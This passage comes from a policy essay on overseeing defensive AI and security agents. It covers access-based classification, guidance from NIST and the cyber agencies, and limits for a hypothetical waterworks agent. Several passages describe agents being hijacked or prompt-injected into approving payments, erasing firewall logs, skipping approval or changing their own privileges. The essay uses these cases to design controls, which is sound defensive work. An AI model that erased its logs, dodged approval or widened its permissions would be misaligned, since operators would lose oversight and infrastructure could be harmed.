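3. Their failures spread widely.
4. A protective label does not reduce these risks.
5. Existing rules do not already deal with them.

The claim about access is true of endpoint security agents and missile batteries, but a honeypot may have almost no access, and a fraud detector that only ranks files for an investigator has little power. Backup programs and build tools often have as much access as security software, without any protective purpose. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the privileges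 an organisation gives an agent "directly determine the level of risk". This supports strict oversight of powerful systems, and of protective systems only when they are powerful.

How often protective systems fail is much less certain. CrowdStrike's customers had received rule updates for years without a comparable disaster, and Microsoft's software isolates tens of thousands of accounts a month, apparently with few complaints, so critics may be generalising from a few failures. Rare failures still matter if they are large enough, and AI agents are probably less dependable than the older products. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that nobody yet knows how to secure an agent completely, that its behaviour can't be trusted once it reads third-party material, and that it may misbehave even when nobody is attacking it. Rescorla advises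 assuming that the model will go wrong and limiting the damage it can do. It is therefore plausible that protective agents will fail often enough to matter, though nobody has good figures.

Failures spread when a supplier can change many machines at once, or when other systems act on an output without checking it. Both conditions also occur outside security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the second with a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner gives it broad access to payments and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can approve payments under the agent's name while the logs look normal. A security agent whose verdicts trigger other programs could fail in the same way. Patriot's errors killed people but did not spread from one battery to the next.

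The record gives little reason to think that protective products are less likely to be hijacked, even though security companies employ people who think about attacks all day and a hijacking would badly damage their reputation. Aqua's Trivy team, for example, admitted that it had neglected its own supply chain. Attackers also have more reason to go after a defensive system than most other software, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns buyers that AI used for defence "is itself a target". A protective purpose does reduce the risk that the user means harm, but only if somebody has verified the purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic try to do for vetted defenders.

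The last premise is only partly true. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses hijacking fairly well but handles mistaken decisions badly. Claimants had a right to a hearing when Michigan accused them, but that right did little for people who never saw the accusation. Outsiders harmed by a safety test can sometimes sue. Most of these rules either give people a remedy after the damage or protect the product from attackers, and few limit how often a system may be wrong.

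The argument supports matching scrutiny to what a system can do, and not reducing it because the system's purpose is good. It doesn't show that every spam filter needs more oversight than every payroll program.

### The argument for exemption

Supporters of exemption can first argue that defensive systems need to act quickly. Attackers now use AI to find and exploit flaws faster, which, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, leaves defenders less warning and less time to respond. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for a "digital immune system" that would contain threats before people know something is wrong. Such a system would lose much of its value if a person had to approve every response.

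Few forms of oversight delay the response to an alarm. A tester can examine an agent months before it faces an attack, and a regulator can read an incident report a week afterwards. The need for speed is a good reason to skip approval for some actions and to shorten a staged release in an emergency, but not to skip testing or record-keeping.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding a missile battery's target criteria or an agency's fraud triggers from the public. But inspectors with clearances can read them, and a claimant can learn which employer reported the disputed wages.

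A more difficult argument is that oversight would add to the disadvantage defenders already have, because small utilities would spend time on compliance while criminals would not. Rescorla thinks that AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. A strict law could also lead a utility with two computer staff to buy no defensive AI at all, leaving its waterworks unprotected.

This is probably the best reason for restraint, but it supports making oversight cheap for defenders more than removing it. Suppose a thorough independent test of a security agent costs €500,000. One small utility could not afford that, but 1,000 utilities using the same product could split the cost and pay €500 each. Nouri similarly wants governments to give small utilities and schools tested tools and instructions for deploying them. A poorly secured agent can also help an attacker, since whoever hijacks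 it gets whatever access it has.

Finally, vendors have some reason to complain about duplicated rules. A company that sells one product in the EU may have to document that product's security under several laws. Where the duties match, legislators can let compliance with one law count towards another, as they did for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A blanket exemption also removes duties that no other law imposes, such as the duty to disclose how accurate the system is.

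### Four positions

Colorado's legislature came closest to outright exemption in 2026, when it excluded fraud prevention and cybersecurity activities from its list of consequential decisions, no matter how much the software influences the outcome. Writers on the subject tend to be more cautious. Wong and Saade, of the R Street Institute think tank, favour voluntary, sector-specific guidelines on how people and AI agents should work together. This would leave most scrutiny to the organisations that use the agents. But they are not asking for exemption, since they want the agents to be secure, explainable and reliable.

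Conditional exemptions are more common. The Pentagon exempts a missile battery from senior review only if a crew supervises it and it targets equipment, and OpenAI relaxes its filters only for customers it has vetted. How well such an exemption works depends on whether its conditions address the actual danger. Vetting customers guards against malicious use, but not against a model attacking the wrong server by mistake.

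A third position is to treat protective systems like any others. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to manage AI security tools under architectural, security and governance standards "consistent with other systems". Nouri wants far more defensive AI but opposes lighter rules for it. He would put it inside the control systems of power grids and water utilities to watch for intruders around the clock, but with the same adversarial testing and supply-chain scrutiny as "any national-security asset", a much higher standard than most office software meets.

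The AI Now Institute takes the strictest position. It advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence at all and does not consider human approval a sufficient remedy.

Applying the same oversight to systems with the same access seems the best default. It avoids arguments about what counts as protective and gives vendors no reason to describe their products narrowly. Conditional exemptions still make sense where a specific check would cause a harmful delay. AI Now's advice is right for an agent with unlimited permissions, but it goes too far for one that can only read logs, as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof of safety.

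### Current guidance from NIST and the cyber agencies

NIST, the US standards institute, has not finished its guidance on defensive AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. One of its three focus areas is the use of AI for cyber defence, including the difficulties this creates. The National Law Review notes that this part of the draft highlights human oversight as a way to stay within the law. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's page for the profile still listed it as "Reviewing Comments" in November.

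A second NIST project will turn general advice into specific security controls. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but so far it has released only an outline for predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) NIST also started a programme in February on technical standards for agents, including identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). An American utility that buys a defensive agent this winter will therefore find no finished NIST text written for that kind of agent.

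The national cyber agencies have moved faster, but their advice is not entirely consistent. In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out an agent that can disconnect computers at a waterworks. But the Australian Signals Directorate, which led that work, also describes defensive AI that carries out several response plans at once, at machine speed, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. It says autonomous actions should be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

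The two documents are easier to reconcile if "low-risk" describes where to start using agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended beginning with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability grows. But the agencies have not specified how much evidence is enough, so a vendor could claim to have enough after a very short trial.

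CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives separate advice for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps. CISA wrote the principles with cyber agencies from several other countries. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that they emphasise human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of abnormal behaviour. All of this guidance is voluntary for utilities unless a law or contract makes it binding.

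### Eight instruments and what each would catch

No single form of oversight would have dealt with all eight cases.

| Instrument | What it would catch or limit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by access and consequence | A security agent that can black out a control room, whatever its brochure promises | Dangers that arise from one customer's own equipment |
| Narrow permissions | The theft of cloud keys through Trivy | Mistakes within the permitted range |
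| Human approval for irreversible actions | Michigan's automatic penalties | Crashes, and errors that a tired reviewer approves |
| Logs the system cannot alter | A hijacked agent that tries to erase its tracks | Actions by tools that nobody monitors, and harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Independent testing | Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft | Faults that a later update introduces |
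| Confidential review | Errors in secret fraud rules or target criteria | Systems the reviewers have no time to examine |
| Incident reports | A fault that looks like bad luck to each customer | The first accident |
| Exemptions that expire | Antivirus exclusions that Orion no longer needs | Harm before the expiry date |

Classification works better when it applies to actions instead of whole products. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to sort an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. An agent may then read logs freely but need approval to shut down a server. Lawmakers could use this approach by asking vendors to list everything a product can change or switch off. Such a list is easier to check than a statement of purpose.

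Permissions tend to accumulate unless someone removes them. A utility might give its agent administrator rights during installation because that is the quickest way to get the agent working, and never revoke them. The six agencies recommend issuing credentials only when an agent needs them and having them expire when the job is done. They also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

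Approval works only if requests are rare, because an operator who gets sixty a day may approve them without reading. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, a prompt injection can cause it to skip approval. The agencies also suggest having several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes. This would help less if the agents all use the same model, because they would share its blind spots.

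The agencies give an example of why logs need protection. A company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad access to files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. They also warn that an agent's tools may act outside the system the company monitors, so even a protected log can be incomplete.

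Testers should work in the buyer's own environment, since the Australian Signals Directorate does not regard vendors' demonstrations as sufficient. Tests of a security agent should include harmless events that look suspicious, such as an engineer logging in from a new laptop at night, because an agent that disconnected everything would get full marks on a test containing only real attacks. The buyer should also practise working without the agent, in case it fails during an attack. If publishing the test results would help an attacker, a cleared reviewer can read them in confidence.

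Incident reports are most useful when somebody combines them. If 400 utilities each suffer one mistaken isolation a year, each may blame its own network, but a regulator who receives all 400 reports can see that the product has a fault. The reports should include near misses, and mistakes that involved no attacker. Utilities may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, so the regulator might have to keep their names confidential.

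If an exemption has an expiry date, the people who benefit from it have to justify it again. CrowdStrike could have let an engineer skip the staged release of an urgent rule for 24 hours, after which the normal procedure would have resumed automatically. A legal exemption might last three years, and renewal could depend on published figures for errors and incidents. Legislators might still renew it out of habit. Vendors would also face some uncertainty, though less than if a court suddenly reinterpreted the law.

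### What the water utility's agent may do alone

The hypothetical agent that guards a city's waterworks is a useful test of these instruments, because it needs to act quickly and can also cut operators off from their plant. A sensible division of its powers might look like this:

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and raise an alarm | At once | The plant keeps running |
| Block an unfamiliar laptop | At once, for 30 minutes | An engineer may lose some time |
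| Isolate an office computer | At once, up to an hourly limit that staff can raise | The mistake is a nuisance and easy to undo |
| Cut the link between the office and plant networks | At once, if staff have rehearsed working without it | Operators keep their screens and controls |
| Isolate the supervisory server or the computer that sends flow readings | Only after an operator approves | Chlorine dosing may go wrong |
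| Restore a machine from a backup | Only after an operator approves | The backup may erase recent settings or evidence |
| Delete logs or change its own permissions | Never | The agent does not need this power |

Isolating the supervisory server can have effects that reconnecting it does not undo. Reconnection takes perhaps a minute, so a vendor could describe the isolation as fully reversible. But if the chlorine controller has been using an old flow reading in the meantime, the utility cannot recover the water that has already left the plant. The utility has to ask whether it can reverse the effects, which its own engineers know better than the vendor does.

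Under these rules, the accident with the engineer's laptop would probably have been minor. The agent would have blocked the laptop and alerted the operator on duty, who could have phoned the engineer. Interrupting an update might also cause problems, so the utility should schedule updates and tell the security team in advance.

A simple program outside the AI model should enforce these limits, so that a hijacked agent cannot ignore them. The operator also needs a way to receive requests that still works during an attack, such as a telephone line. The utility must decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. It could reasonably choose to wait five minutes, cut the link to the outside world if it is still open, and leave the supervisory server connected while the calls continue. This could be the wrong choice in a severe attack, but it is better for engineers to think it through in advance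 than to leave the decision to the agent during the attack.

A new agent should start with fewer powers than the table allows. For the first few months it could only recommend actions, while staff record how many recommendations were right. Those records would provide the evidence the agencies want before an organisation grants more autonomy.

### When a check is worth its delay

A check is worth its delay when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the loss from slower defence. For human approval, this means comparing

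(mistaken actions the reviewer stops) × (loss from each mistake)

with

(real attacks) × (chance that waiting lets the attack do extra damage) × (size of that damage).

Suppose many utilities use the same agent, approval takes five minutes, and the reviewer stops 80 per cent of the agent's mistakes. The invented figures below cover 100 proposals to isolate an office computer and 100 to isolate a supervisory server.

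| | Office computer | Supervisory server |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistaken proposals | 10 | 50 |
| Mistakes the reviewer stops | 8 | 40 |
| Loss from each mistake | €500 | €100,000 |
| **Loss the check prevents** | **€4,000** | **€4,000,000** |
| Real attacks | 90 | 50 |
| Chance of extra damage from waiting | 5% | 2% |
| Size of that damage | €200,000 | €2,000,000 |
| **Loss from slower defence** | **€900,000** | **€2,000,000** |

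Requiring approval is a bad idea for the office computers, because it would save a few people half a day's work but give intruders time to spread. It is worth requiring for the server, where the agent makes more mistakes and each one does much more harm.

The result for the server is fairly fragile, however. If the chance of damage grows steadily with time, approval stops being worthwhile once it takes more than ten minutes, so a utility with nobody on duty at night might do better to let the agent act. Reviewers can also reject real alarms. If they rejected one of the 50, and the attack then caused €2 million of damage, the check would lose its remaining advantage.

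The answer also changes as the agent improves. If only 20 of the 100 server proposals were mistaken, the reviewer would prevent €1.6 million of loss, but waiting during the 80 real attacks would cost €3.2 million. The utility should then drop the approval step, or at least make it faster. Like an exemption, an approval rule could outlast its usefulness if it has no review date.

The calculation leaves out staff time, crudely represents illness as a sum of money, and applies only to checks that slow the response. Protected logs, testing before installation and incident reports cost money but don't give an attacker more time, so they need to prevent much less harm to be worthwhile.

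A utility can't do the calculation without knowing how often the agent is wrong. No EU law yet gives it a right to that figure, but it can ask before it buys. The Australian Signals Directorate tells buyers to request false-positive and false-negative figures from real operations instead of relying on marketing claims. A large utility can refuse to sign a contract without these figures, but a small one may need a regulator, or a group of utilities buying together, to request them on its behalf.
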